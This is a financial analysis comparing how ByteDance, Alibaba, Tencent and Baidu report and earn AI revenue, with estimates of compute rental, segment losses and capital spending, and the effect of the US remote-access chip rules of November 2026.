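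Li's explanation fits the other figures better. ByteDance's valuation had risen sharply by March 2026, and Bloomberg Law reported that the company earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, which would be more than in 2024. That figure and Lv's $9 billion can both be right only if they are based on different definitions of profit, such as profit before and after the charges Li described.

AI equipment alone could hardly have caused such a large fall in profit. If $70 billion was more than double ByteDance's 2025 capital spending, the company spent less than $35 billion that year. Spread over five years, the depreciation would be less than $7 billion a year, while profit fell by more than $23 billion. Rent, salaries and research reduce profit immediately and may have added several billion more. The source was therefore probably right that AI spending hurt profit, but probably wrong that it explains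 most of the fall.

### The first half of 2026

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Revenue grew about 30% to $120 billion, so costs must have risen faster than sales. The net margin was about 16.7%, compared with 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

These figures are also relevant to the dispute. A single-digit decline means ByteDance earned between $20 billion and about $22 billion in the first half of 2025. To finish that year with $9 billion, it would have had to lose more than $11 billion in the second half, then earn $20 billion in the next six months while AI spending was still increasing. A large accounting charge could produce that pattern. The leaked half-year profit may also exclude such charges, in which case there was no second-half loss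 to explain.

If ByteDance had kept its margin at the 22% to 24% of the first half of 2025, its profit in the first half of 2026 would have been roughly $26 billion to $29 billion, or $6 billion to $9 billion more than it was. Large models brought in only an estimated $0.9 billion or so in the first half of 2026, assuming steady monthly growth. AI was probably the main reason for the lower margin, as press reports suggest, but the expansion of TikTok's online shopping may have contributed.

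ByteDance can afford this spending for some time. It secured a $29.6 billion loan, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). The company originally sought $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan runs for three years and can be extended to five. ByteDance planned to use the money mainly for general corporate purposes, so not all of it will go to AI.

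### How chip supply limits revenue

ByteDance cannot get enough chips just by spending more. With a fixed number, it can increase revenue by raising prices, getting more tokens from each chip, or taking capacity away from free users and training. Volcano Engine took the third option when it moved Seedance capacity to business customers. If sales keep growing at 30% a month, they will double in less than three months, and efficiency is unlikely to improve that quickly for long.

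**Nvidia chips.** ByteDance has reportedly bought more AI chips than any other Chinese company, according to Caixin Global. Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Feng reported that by 9 May Beijing had not allowed Chinese companies to import it. Beijing's approval would not have ended the shortage. The Financial Times expected ByteDance to buy 20,000 H200s, which would cost about $400 million, or less than 2% of the original AI budget.

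**Chinese chips.** ByteDance gave Chinese chipmakers a larger share of its 2026 budget to reduce political risk and because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei and Cambricon are its long-standing suppliers. Analysts thought Iluvatar CoreX was the best placed of the smaller chipmakers to gain (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*).

TechNode reported that ByteDance is developing its own inference chips. A successful design could lower the cost of each token and free more Nvidia chips for training. But ByteDance would still need a factory to make the chips, and manufacturing capacity is scarce too.

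**Data centres abroad.** ByteDance's overseas expansion includes a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. It also rents capacity from other companies, which has given it legal access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, though new American rules now restrict this access.

### The US rules of November 2026

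The US Commerce Department filed the rules for public inspection on 16 November, and they took effect three days later. They close what the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way around existing limits on chip shipments.

Before November, companies needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to a business headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. But a foreign data centre could still buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the licence requirement to chips for any data centre that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a business headquartered in China. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries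 of Chinese parents, so ByteDance would not avoid it by renting through BytePlus. Officials will consider each application individually.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. ByteDance's system for training large models can use tens of thousands of chips, according to Lv. Splitting the work between sites may not keep ByteDance under the threshold, because data centres that share resources as a single network count together.

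Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chip exports.

The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies and online shops. A foreign data centre can therefore run TikTok's video recommendations without a licence, but it needs one to run Seedance for ByteDance above the threshold. The exemption protects part of the business that pays for ByteDance's AI spending, but the rules still restrict the computing behind its model services. Seedance is particularly exposed because half of its revenue comes from abroad.

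A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. ByteDance's Thai project would have needed licences for its own Nvidia chips anyway. Local companies that might have bought chips and rented them to ByteDance now need licences too.

The rules also make it harder to replace Nvidia, because they leave chip designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a foreign factory should be exempt from the licence requirement. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then suspended some orders from Chinese designers and generally directed them to much older production methods, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, and SMIC, the largest,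 has had difficulty expanding.

ByteDance has nevertheless begun to move part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to its own chips and those of Huawei and Cambricon. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance had not decided how much to move, because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules. Alibaba has warned that its cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45%. ByteDance has given no comparable forecast. If it cannot replace the overseas capacity, it will have to choose between serving more customers, training new models and keeping Doubao free.

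## Alibaba's two measures of AI revenue

The broader of Alibaba's two measures, *AI-related product revenue*, was running at 71.7 billion yuan a year in the September quarter of 2026. The narrower one, revenue from *model and application services*, had passed 16 billion yuan a year in August. Most of the difference probably comes from renting out AI chips.

### What each measure counts

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 20 August that the broad measure covers AI compute, model services and AI applications, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

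The narrow measure excludes compute and combines sales of access to models with sales of what Alibaba Cloud (2026) calls "AI-native software". Much of the model revenue comes through Model Studio, called Bailian in China. Customers use Qwen and other models on this platform, which is similar to Volcano Engine's Volcano Ark.

Suppose a carmaker buys four services from Alibaba's cloud arm. Alibaba would probably count them like this:

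| Purchase | AI-related product revenue | Model and application services |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented to train a driving model | Yes | No |
| Qwen tokens bought through Model Studio | Yes | Yes |
| Subscription to an AI coding tool | Yes | Yes |
| Storage for ordinary business records | No | No |

AI agents also need ordinary processors, storage and databases, and Wu said that agents had greatly increased demand for these. Alibaba sells them as traditional cloud products, so even the broad measure probably excludes them.

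Subscriptions to QwenWork, Alibaba's AI assistant for offices, may count in the narrow figure but not in the broad one. Wu expects office agents to add to the narrow figure, but Alibaba reports AI-related product revenue as part of its cloud segment, and QwenWork belongs to another segment. The amount was probably small in August, when QwenWork was new.

AI-related product revenue is also easier for outsiders to check. Alibaba states this recognised revenue in its quarterly results, and multiplying the quarterly figure by four gives a run rate. For model and application services, executives announce only what Alibaba calls annualised recurring revenue (ARR), and they have not said whether they calculate it from a month, a week or some other period.

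### AI-related product revenue in 2026

| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Run rate (billion yuan) | Run rate (billion US dollars) | Share of cloud sales to outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 8.971 | 35.9 | 5.2 | 30% |
| April–June | 12.376 | 49.5 | 7.3 | 35% |
| July–September | 17.918 | 71.7 | over 10 | 49% (recurring sales only) |

The quarterly amounts come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), except those for the September quarter, which come from Wei and Lu's *阿里AI云与算力服务收入约609.73亿元* (2026).

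Revenue grew 38% from the first quarter to the second and 45% from the second to the third. Wu has called AI products the core engine of the cloud's faster growth. They accounted for 5.5 billion of the 12.5 billion yuan that the cloud segment added between the June and September quarters, so more than half of the increase came from other sources.

The 35% and 49% shares in the last column, three months apart, are not directly comparable because Alibaba changed the denominator. Until June, it compared AI revenue with its cloud arm's total revenue from outside customers. In November, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Wu compared it with external *recurring* revenue. That smaller total excludes "compute equipment solutions", Wei and Lu reported. It consists mainly of cloud services that customers pay for by use or subscription, along with renewals of licences and software.

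A rough calculation gives the September share on the old basis:

1. In the June quarter, 12.376 billion yuan was 35% of external cloud revenue, so external revenue was about 35.4 billion. That was 73% of the whole cloud segment.
2. The segment's revenue in the September quarter of 2025 was about 39.9 billion yuan. If 73% of that also came from outside, external revenue was 29.1 billion.
3. External revenue then grew by 64%, to about 47.7 billion.
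4. AI revenue of 17.918 billion is 38% of 47.7 billion.

On a like-for-like basis, then, the share probably rose by about three percentage points instead of fourteen. The change also makes one of Wu's forecasts look closer to coming true than it is. In May, Wu expected AI products to pass 50% of external cloud revenue in about a year. They had reached 38%.

The same calculation suggests that compute equipment solutions brought in roughly 11 billion yuan in the September quarter. Judging by the name, these are complete systems that customers buy rather than capacity they rent. AI-related product revenue probably excludes them, because Wu gives it as a share of a total from which Alibaba excludes them.

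### Model and application services

| Date | ARR (billion yuan) | ARR (billion US dollars) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June quarter 2026 | over 10 | 1.5 | Forecast in May |
| August 2026 | over 16 | 2.4 | Reported on 20 August |
| End of 2026 | over 30 | 4.4 | Target |

An ARR of 16 billion yuan equals about 1.33 billion yuan a month. If ARR was exactly 10 billion yuan at the end of June, it grew by roughly 26% a month over the next two months. It would need to grow by only 17% a month from August to reach 30 billion yuan in December. An analyst asked on the August call whether Alibaba would change the year-end target, and the company kept it.

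Alibaba does not appear to have updated its August ARR figure, which is probably well out of date. In his prepared remarks on 19 November, Wu credited model services with part of the cloud business's growth but gave no new ARR.

Executives described the 16 billion yuan in two ways on the August call. In opening remarks, Wu attributed it to "model and application services, including MaaS". Later, an executive answering a question called it the ARR of the MaaS business, which would exclude applications. Wu's description is more likely to be right because it matches the wording of the May forecast. The 16 billion may therefore include some application revenue as well as revenue from model services.

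The figure also includes income from other companies' models. Alibaba's own models bring in most of the revenue, but third-party revenue is not small, according to StatementDog's summary of an executive's answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, runs on Alibaba's chips and serves outside customers. The executive said profit margins on Alibaba's own and third-party models were similar, so Alibaba has little financial reason to push customers towards Qwen.

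The narrow measure, however, misses some of the money Qwen brings in. Alibaba releases the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many Qwen models, so anyone can download and run them. These models include Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship in August. By that month, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing. If the company runs Qwen on chips rented from Alibaba, the rent counts as compute, even though the company may have chosen Alibaba because of the model.

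Demand for Model Studio had already grown quickly before Alibaba reported an ARR. Alibaba said the platform had eight times as many customers in March 2026 as a year earlier. Alibaba had also begun to sell token plans and agents for particular industries.

### How much of the broad figure is compute rental

Alibaba has not published a split between compute and everything else, but its two measures allow an estimate. The September quarter ran from July to September, so its average run rate of 71.7 billion yuan is a fair guide to mid-August. Model and application services had passed 16 billion at about that time:

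16 ÷ 71.7 = 22%

The remaining 78%, or about 56 billion yuan a year, is probably almost all compute rental. Compute's share is slightly higher if the narrow measure includes QwenWork subscriptions that the broad one leaves out. Dividing 16 billion by the 49.5 billion yuan that Alibaba announced on the same day gives 32% for model services, which is too high because the 16 billion is based on August and the 49.5 billion on the average for April to June.

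Other AI developers rent part of this compute, though nobody outside Alibaba knows how much. In November, Wu mentioned demand from AI labs for training and inference. Wu also named large state-owned companies and firms in manufacturing, cars, robotics and biotechnology. Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, adds internet companies and financial services to the list.

By early August, more than 650 outside customers in over 20 industries had used the Zhenwu AI chips designed by T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. More than 30 carmakers and autonomous driving companies were using them in the spring. Demand extends beyond AI labs, but a few labs could still account for much of the revenue, because a lab that trains a large model can rent thousands of chips for months.

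This matters when someone adds up the AI revenue of several companies. Suppose a start-up sells 100 yuan of tokens and pays Alibaba 60 yuan to rent the chips that produced them. Together they report 160 yuan of revenue, but customers have spent only 100 yuan on AI. The more compute Alibaba rents to model companies, the more a simple sum overstates what Chinese customers spend.

Some of the growth in rental income comes from higher prices. Chips are scarce, and an Alibaba executive said in August that the company could charge more when it signed new customers or renewed contracts. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, credited "robust pricing power" for the quarter's strong results. If Alibaba raises the rent on a group of chips from 100 to 120 yuan, AI revenue from those chips grows by 20% with no increase in use.

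Customers have also been paying more in advance for cloud services, which partly offset Alibaba's cash outflow in the September quarter, Yicai reported. These prepayments are not yet counted in the 17.9 billion yuan, but they may show that companies are reserving capacity because they expect the shortage to continue. Wu believes it will last until at least 2030.

### Sales within the group

Alibaba's shopping, mapping and entertainment businesses also use Alibaba's cloud, and the cloud segment counts what they pay as revenue. The segment's revenue in the June quarter was 48.4 billion yuan. By the calculation above, outside customers paid about 35.4 billion of that, which leaves 13 billion, or 27%, from within the group. Alibaba subtracts such internal payments when it adds its segments together. It subtracted 18.3 billion yuan across all segments that quarter, which is large enough to include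 the estimated 13 billion.

AI-related product revenue seems to exclude these internal sales. In the March results, Wu said that external cloud revenue had grown by 40%, "with AI-related products accounting for 30% of this revenue". Taken literally, his statement means that all the AI revenue in that calculation came from outside customers. The later comparisons with external revenue also support this reading.

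However, this evidence depends on Wu's wording. Alibaba could have divided total AI sales by external revenue. If a fifth of the June quarter's AI revenue had come from within the group, the run rate for outside customers would have been 39.6 billion yuan instead of 49.5 billion.

Alibaba has made no comparable statement about internal use of its model and application services. The Qwen app and the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, both use models heavily. Calling the revenue "recurring" does not rule out internal use, because an internal department can pay every month too.

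### Profits in the cloud, losses in the labs

Alibaba reorganised its accounts into new segments starting with the June quarter. *AI Cloud and Compute Services* combines the cloud business with T-Head. *AI Labs and Applications* contains the Qwen consumer business, QwenWork and the laboratories that develop Qwen.

Alibaba measures each segment's profit by adjusted EBITA, or earnings before interest, taxes and amortisation (the gradual write-off of intangible assets such as acquired brands). Adjusted EBITA also excludes some unusual items and the cost of shares given to staff, but it deducts the depreciation of servers, a major cost of a cloud business. In the table, a minus sign marks a loss.

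| Quarter | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Cloud profit (billion yuan) | AI Labs revenue (billion yuan) | AI Labs result (billion yuan) | Combined result (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 48.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | −13.9 | −8.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 61.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 | −10.5 | −1.7 |

Alibaba's cloud profit margin rose from 9.1% in the March quarter to 11.6% in June and 14.5% in September. Wu says AI products have much higher gross margins than the average cloud product, but Alibaba has not published the figures. The company also cut back some low-margin business, which alone would have raised the average margin.

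The cloud segment's margin makes AI look more profitable than it is, because much of the cost falls on the AI Labs and Applications segment. When a customer buys Qwen tokens through Model Studio, the cloud segment reports the sale, while AI Labs and Applications reports the laboratories' spending on developing Qwen. Alibaba has not said how much, if anything, the cloud segment pays the laboratories for using their models.

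The Qwen app also seems likely to run on Alibaba's own cloud, in which case part of its inference cost could be revenue for the cloud segment. Adding the cloud and AI Labs segments together removes this effect. Their combined loss shrank by 6.5 billion yuan in one quarter, about half from higher cloud profit and half from smaller losses at AI Labs.

The combined figure includes profit from storage, databases and other conventional cloud services, so AI alone probably lost more than 1.7 billion yuan in the September quarter.

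**The Qwen app.** Alibaba spent heavily on advertising the chatbot early in the year. Caixin Global reported that Qwen passed 300 million monthly users in February after a 3-billion-yuan Spring Festival promotion. QuestMobile counted 167 million in June. The two counts may be based on different methods, but some of the February users probably came only for the promotion. AI Labs lost much less in the June quarter than in the previous one, which Xu attributed to lower marketing costs for the app.

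Qwen now helps people shop, travel and order from local businesses. By August, 250 million people had used it for their first AI-assisted purchase or other shopping task. Alibaba has not disclosed the resulting income, and commissions on these sales might appear in its shopping business instead. Alibaba (2026) says the app began charging for professional features only in August.

Alibaba sells QwenWork, its office assistant, through its cloud business and its workplace chat software, DingTalk. A later version serves teams as well as individuals, and in October Alibaba added an edition that connects to merchants' data on Taobao and Tmall. Wu said in November that a growing share of the merchants using this edition paid for it, but he gave no numbers.

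QwenWork and the Qwen app's paid plans can't account for most of the revenue at AI Labs and Applications, because the businesses in that segment already had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025, more than a year before either was introduced. But growth sped up after August, from 16% in the June quarter to 51% in the September quarter. Rao reported that Alibaba attributed the faster growth mainly to demand for AI agents.

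Some of Alibaba's AI products belong to neither segment. Accio, an AI tool for companies that trade internationally, had 100,000 paying business customers by the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026). Accio is part of the e-commerce group, so its fees may fall outside both measures of AI revenue.

### How growth uses up cash

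Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan on equipment and other long-lived assets in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. Most of this went to cloud infrastructure. By the end of June it had spent half of its three-year budget of 380 billion yuan.

The company says that its AI equipment pays for itself in about three years and should last five. An executive used this to explain why fast growth consumes cash. If equipment that cost 100 yuan pays for itself in three years, it brings in about 33 yuan a year. That is just enough to buy the 33 yuan of new equipment Alibaba needs to grow by 33%. To grow by 53%, it has to spend 53 yuan and get the other 20 yuan elsewhere.

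Alibaba hopes to shorten the payback period to two and a half years by using more T-Head chips and selling more model services. Equipment that cost 100 yuan would then bring in 40 yuan a year, enough to pay for 40% growth. The example excludes the cost of replacing old machines. It also assumes that customers rent new chips at once and that rents stay high, which is likely only while compute is scarce.

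Money from investors has helped cover the gap. In August, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and said it would spend all of it on AI, mainly on infrastructure.

### The lower growth forecast for 2027

In August, Alibaba expected cloud growth to keep accelerating, and it rose from 45% to 53% the following quarter. In November, Wu forecast growth of only 30% to 45% for the next year, because the new American chip rules would affect Alibaba's products and services and had made its supply chain uncertain.

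Wu expects growth to return to more than 50% in 2028, according to ifeng. Alibaba may also lower its long-term goal of building 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by how much electricity its data centres can use. Weak demand does not seem to be the problem, since Wu said customers still wanted more compute than the market could supply.

T-Head is supposed to fill part of the gap. It plans to start mass production of its V900 chip in the first quarter of 2027, and Alibaba expects to offer large V900 clusters commercially in the second quarter. Alibaba says the V900 has three times the computing performance of the current M890. Any delay would leave the cloud business short of chips for longer. Alibaba does not expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

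Alibaba has nevertheless kept its target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in 2030, with a profit margin above 20%. That will be hard to reach after a slow year. By the estimates above, external revenue was about 113 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. If the December quarter only matches the September quarter, the year's total will be 161 billion yuan, or $23.7 billion. Growth of 30% to 45% in 2027 and 50% in 2028 would bring annual revenue to between $46 billion and $52 billion. Alibaba would then have to grow by 39% to 47% a year in 2029 and 2030 to reach its target.

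The investment bank Mizuho sees the American rules as a delay and thinks scarcity could support cloud prices and margins, ifeng reported. Alibaba can also move some of its chips from rental to model services, which it describes as a higher-margin business. The narrow measure could then keep growing quickly while the broad one slows.

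## What Tencent and Baidu disclose

Alibaba and Baidu publish totals for their AI revenue, but Tencent does not. Baidu reported 13.2 billion yuan for the September quarter of 2026. Annualized, that is 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.8 billion), nearly twice the $4 billion that ByteDance announced. But four-fifths of Baidu's total comes from cloud infrastructure and advertising, and ByteDance probably left most such revenue out of its figure.

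### Where AI appears in Tencent's accounts

Tencent's results announcement for the September quarter divides revenue of 207.3 billion yuan by business. AI plays some part in several of these businesses.

| Business | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier | Tencent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in China | 47.6 | +11% | Growth of particular games, such as *Delta Force* |
| Games abroad | 18.9 | −9% | Unusually strong sales a year earlier |
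| Marketing services (advertising) | 43.0 | +19% | AI recommendations, short dramas and larger advertising budgets |
| FinTech and Business Services | 63.7 | +9% | Cloud services, consumer loans and wealth management |
| Cloud services, within the row above | Not published | +35% | Demand for AI and expansion abroad |

Tencent does not attribute any of its growth in games to AI. AI may make games cheaper to produce, but that would not add to revenue.

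Tencent's accounts have no separate line for AI, but the company reports its adjusted operating profit with and without "new AI products". These are mainly the Hunyuan (Hy) models, the Yuanbao chatbot, the coding tool CodeBuddy, the office assistant WorkBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. Profit was 68.1 billion yuan with them and 83.3 billion without, so they lost 15.2 billion in one quarter. The growth rates in the announcement imply a loss of about 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 4.5 billion a year earlier.

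A loss of 15.2 billion yuan could come from revenue of 1 billion and costs of 16.2 billion, or from revenue of 5 billion and costs of 20.2 billion. Outsiders therefore cannot work out these products' revenue from their losses.

### Advertising gains

Tencent's advertising revenue was 6.8 billion yuan higher than in the September quarter of 2025. Over a year, that increase would come to 27.2 billion yuan, almost exactly ByteDance's large-model run rate.

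According to Tencent, AI contributed by improving the systems that choose advertisements and content for each user, and through new publisher tools that insert advertisements automatically and adjust when and for how long they appear. But Huxiu's *小微日活3000万* (2026), a commentary on the results call, treats short dramas as the biggest factor. It also reports that users of Video Accounts, WeChat's short-video service, saw over 50% more advertisements. Tencent would earn more from those extra views even if its targeting had not improved.

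Tencent has not said how much of the increase came from AI. A quarter of it would be worth 6.8 billion yuan ($1 billion) a year, and half would be worth 13.6 billion yuan ($2 billion).

Tencent's gross margin in advertising fell from 57% to 52%, which the company attributes to the cost of running AI and to content for its short-drama service. Advertising revenue rose by 6.8 billion yuan, but gross profit rose by only 2 billion. At the previous year's margin, gross profit would have risen by nearly 3.9 billion.

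Tencent counts any revenue that AI adds to its advertising business as advertising revenue, as ByteDance appears to do. If Tencent instead counted all advertising that its AI systems help to place as AI revenue, it could report up to 172 billion yuan ($25 billion) a year, more than six times ByteDance's $4 billion, with no change in its total revenue.

### The size of Tencent's cloud business

Cloud revenue is closer to what ByteDance measured, but Tencent discloses only its growth rate, which rose to 35% from 21%, according to Huxiu. Zhidongxi's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) notes that Tencent did not give an amount for cloud revenue. It also reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on the call that cloud revenue from renting out AI chips grew by more than 30%.

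The segment's accounts set a rough upper limit on Tencent's cloud revenue. Revenue from FinTech and Business Services rose by 5.5 billion yuan from a year earlier. If the cloud business grew by 35% and accounted for all of that increase, its revenue rose from 15.7 billion yuan to 21.1 billion. The more revenue from payments, loans and the rest of the segment grew, the smaller the cloud business must be.

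| Assumed growth of the rest of the segment | Cloud revenue in the September quarter (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21.1 |
| 3% | 15.8 |
| 5% | 11.6 |
| 7% | 6.8 |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high, because Tencent says revenue from loans and wealth management grew. The published figures are not enough to determine which of the other estimates is closest.

Cloud revenue also includes ordinary servers and storage. At Alibaba, AI products made up 35% of cloud sales to outside customers in the June quarter. The same share at Tencent would give AI revenue of 9.5 billion to 30 billion yuan a year ($1.4 billion to $4.4 billion), and the top of that range is above ByteDance's $4 billion. Tencent's real share could be quite different, but entering zero for Tencent in a table of Chinese AI revenue would be wrong.

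### WorkBuddy's $500 million

The only revenue figure Tencent has published for an AI product is WorkBuddy's run rate of $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) a year. The assistant had been on sale for eight months and already earned more than twice as much as Tencent Meeting, the company's video-conferencing service. Lau said 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers.

The figure comes to about 9.3 million yuan a day, an eighth of ByteDance's daily 74 million in July. It is also four months newer. WorkBuddy's revenue in the September quarter was more than five times that of the June quarter, so the product must have been much smaller in July.

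Huxiu points out that the seven days Tencent annualised were unusually favourable. They fell shortly after the release of the Hy4 model on 4 November and around the end of a free promotion on 15 November. On the day Hy4 reached WorkBuddy, so many users hit their limits that Tencent increased capacity tenfold, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Some of that demand may have lasted, but one week is too short a period to tell how much.

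Lau also described the $500 million as *gross revenue*, the total before Tencent pays its suppliers. When a customer uses another developer's model in WorkBuddy, Tencent may have to pay that developer part of the money. Adding the two companies' revenue together would then count that part twice, as with start-ups that rent chips from Alibaba.

This could affect a large part of the total. Lau called WorkBuddy the biggest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model. Because the weights are public, Tencent can run some of these models on its own machines instead of paying the developer for each token. It has not said how often it does so.

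Most of WorkBuddy's revenue depends on how much customers use it. Lau said this suits China better than the fixed subscriptions of older business software, partly because customers cannot pirate a service that runs in the cloud. Some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. At that rate, one user would pay about as much in a year as 1,400 average daily users, so losing a few heavy users could affect revenue more than a change in the number of people who open the app.

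The same is true of token counts. WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, over half of Doubao's total in June, and Tencent believes this makes WorkBuddy China's largest AI application. But WorkBuddy earns only about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, compared with 0.41 yuan for ByteDance. The free promotion probably explains part of the difference, since it was still running when Tencent counted the tokens in early November.

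### Hunyuan, Yuanbao and Xiaowei

Tencent publishes test results and token volumes for its Hunyuan models but not their revenue. At release, Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard. A smaller version, Hy4 flash, followed on 16 November and processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. In Tencent's internal test, it completes a task at a twentieth of Hy4's cost.

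Outside developers can buy both models through TokenHub, Tencent Cloud's model marketplace. These sales are probably Tencent's closest equivalent to Volcano Engine's model services. Tencent says they grew substantially in the September quarter but doesn't give an amount or a percentage.

Tencent has published no revenue for Yuanbao either. In Huxiu's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026), Liu Shiyu judged that the chatbot had fallen short of expectations. Xiaowei has done better, with 30 million daily users while Tencent is still testing it with part of WeChat's audience. Tencent is connecting it to shops and mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat. If Xiaowei leads someone to buy from a WeChat shop, Tencent may well report the fee with its other shopping revenue, where outsiders could not identify it as AI income.

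### Renting out chips or using them

A year earlier, a chip shortage was limiting Tencent's cloud growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Tencent doesn't have enough chips for every use, so it has to decide which uses come first.

If Tencent rents a chip to a customer, the rent counts as cloud revenue straight away. If it uses the chip to choose advertisements, any gain appears as advertising revenue. A chip used to train the next Hunyuan model brings in no revenue until the model is ready, and one used to answer questions in Yuanbao may never bring in any directly.

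Suppose Tencent could rent out a chip for 100 yuan a day or use it to improve its advertising and bring in 150 yuan. If other costs are equal, Tencent earns more by keeping the chip, but its cloud revenue is 100 yuan a day lower than if it had rented the chip out. A ranking by AI revenue would therefore make Tencent look weaker, even though it made the more profitable choice. Renting out chips raises Alibaba's broad measure, which is probably mostly compute rental.

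Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, said that in 2026 the company had allocated more computing power to model services and chip rental, and that this and WorkBuddy had sped up cloud growth. Li Jiayi (2026) reports in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that the cloud business's gross margin improved for the same reasons. Part of the faster growth therefore came from Tencent's decision to sell more capacity, which customers may already have wanted.

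The American rules of November 2026 could make the choice harder again. Lau said they would affect Hunyuan's training, so the next version would take longer. Tencent will also withdraw from some prepaid computing contracts. It does not expect an immediate effect on inference or cloud revenue.

### Capital spending of 65.1 billion or 81.4 billion yuan

Press reports give two amounts for Tencent's capital spending in the September quarter. One is 65.1 billion yuan, the cash Tencent paid during the quarter. DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) reports that this was 226% higher than a year earlier. The other is Tencent's own figure for capital expenditure, 81.4 billion yuan, which is more than six times the 13 billion yuan of a year earlier.

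Capital expenditure and cash payments can differ because companies often receive equipment in one quarter and pay for it in another. If Tencent receives servers in September and pays for them in November, the purchase can count towards capital expenditure in the September quarter and cash payments in the December quarter.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 |
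| January–March 2026 | 31.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 |

Analysts had expected about 55 billion yuan for the latest quarter, according to Liu. The first nine months totaled 166 billion yuan, already more than ByteDance's original AI budget for the whole year. Li Jiayi reported that Tencent's definition also covers offices, land and intellectual property such as software, though most of the increase went into AI infrastructure.

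Neither amount includes computing that Tencent paid for in advance. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. It would have been plus 16.9 billion without the advance payments, so those payments came to 86 billion, more than Tencent paid for equipment and buildings. Cash payments for capital spending and computing totaled 151 billion yuan in three months, nearly three-quarters of Tencent's revenue for the period.

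Some of this computing is for Tencent's own models and products, and some is for cloud customers. Tencent does not disclose the split, so the spending cannot be used as a substitute for an AI revenue figure.

Tencent began July with 58.2 billion yuan more in cash than debt and ended September with 13.7 billion more in debt than cash. Management expects the pressure from investment to ease considerably in 2028, according to East Money's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026)

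### Baidu's three AI lines

Baidu reports its video-streaming company, iQiyi, separately from what it calls its general business, which had revenue of 25 billion yuan in the September quarter. According to East Money's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026), Baidu divides this revenue into traditional business, other revenue and "core AI-powered business", which has three lines.

| Line | July–September 2025 (billion yuan) | April–June 2026 (billion yuan) | July–September 2026 (billion yuan) | Change over a year |
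|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −15% |
| **Total** | **9.6** | **12.5** | **13.2** | **+37%** |

The June amounts are estimates based on the quarterly growth rates in China Business Herald's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) and East Money's report. Cloud infrastructure grew by 4 billion yuan over the year, more than the AI business as a whole.

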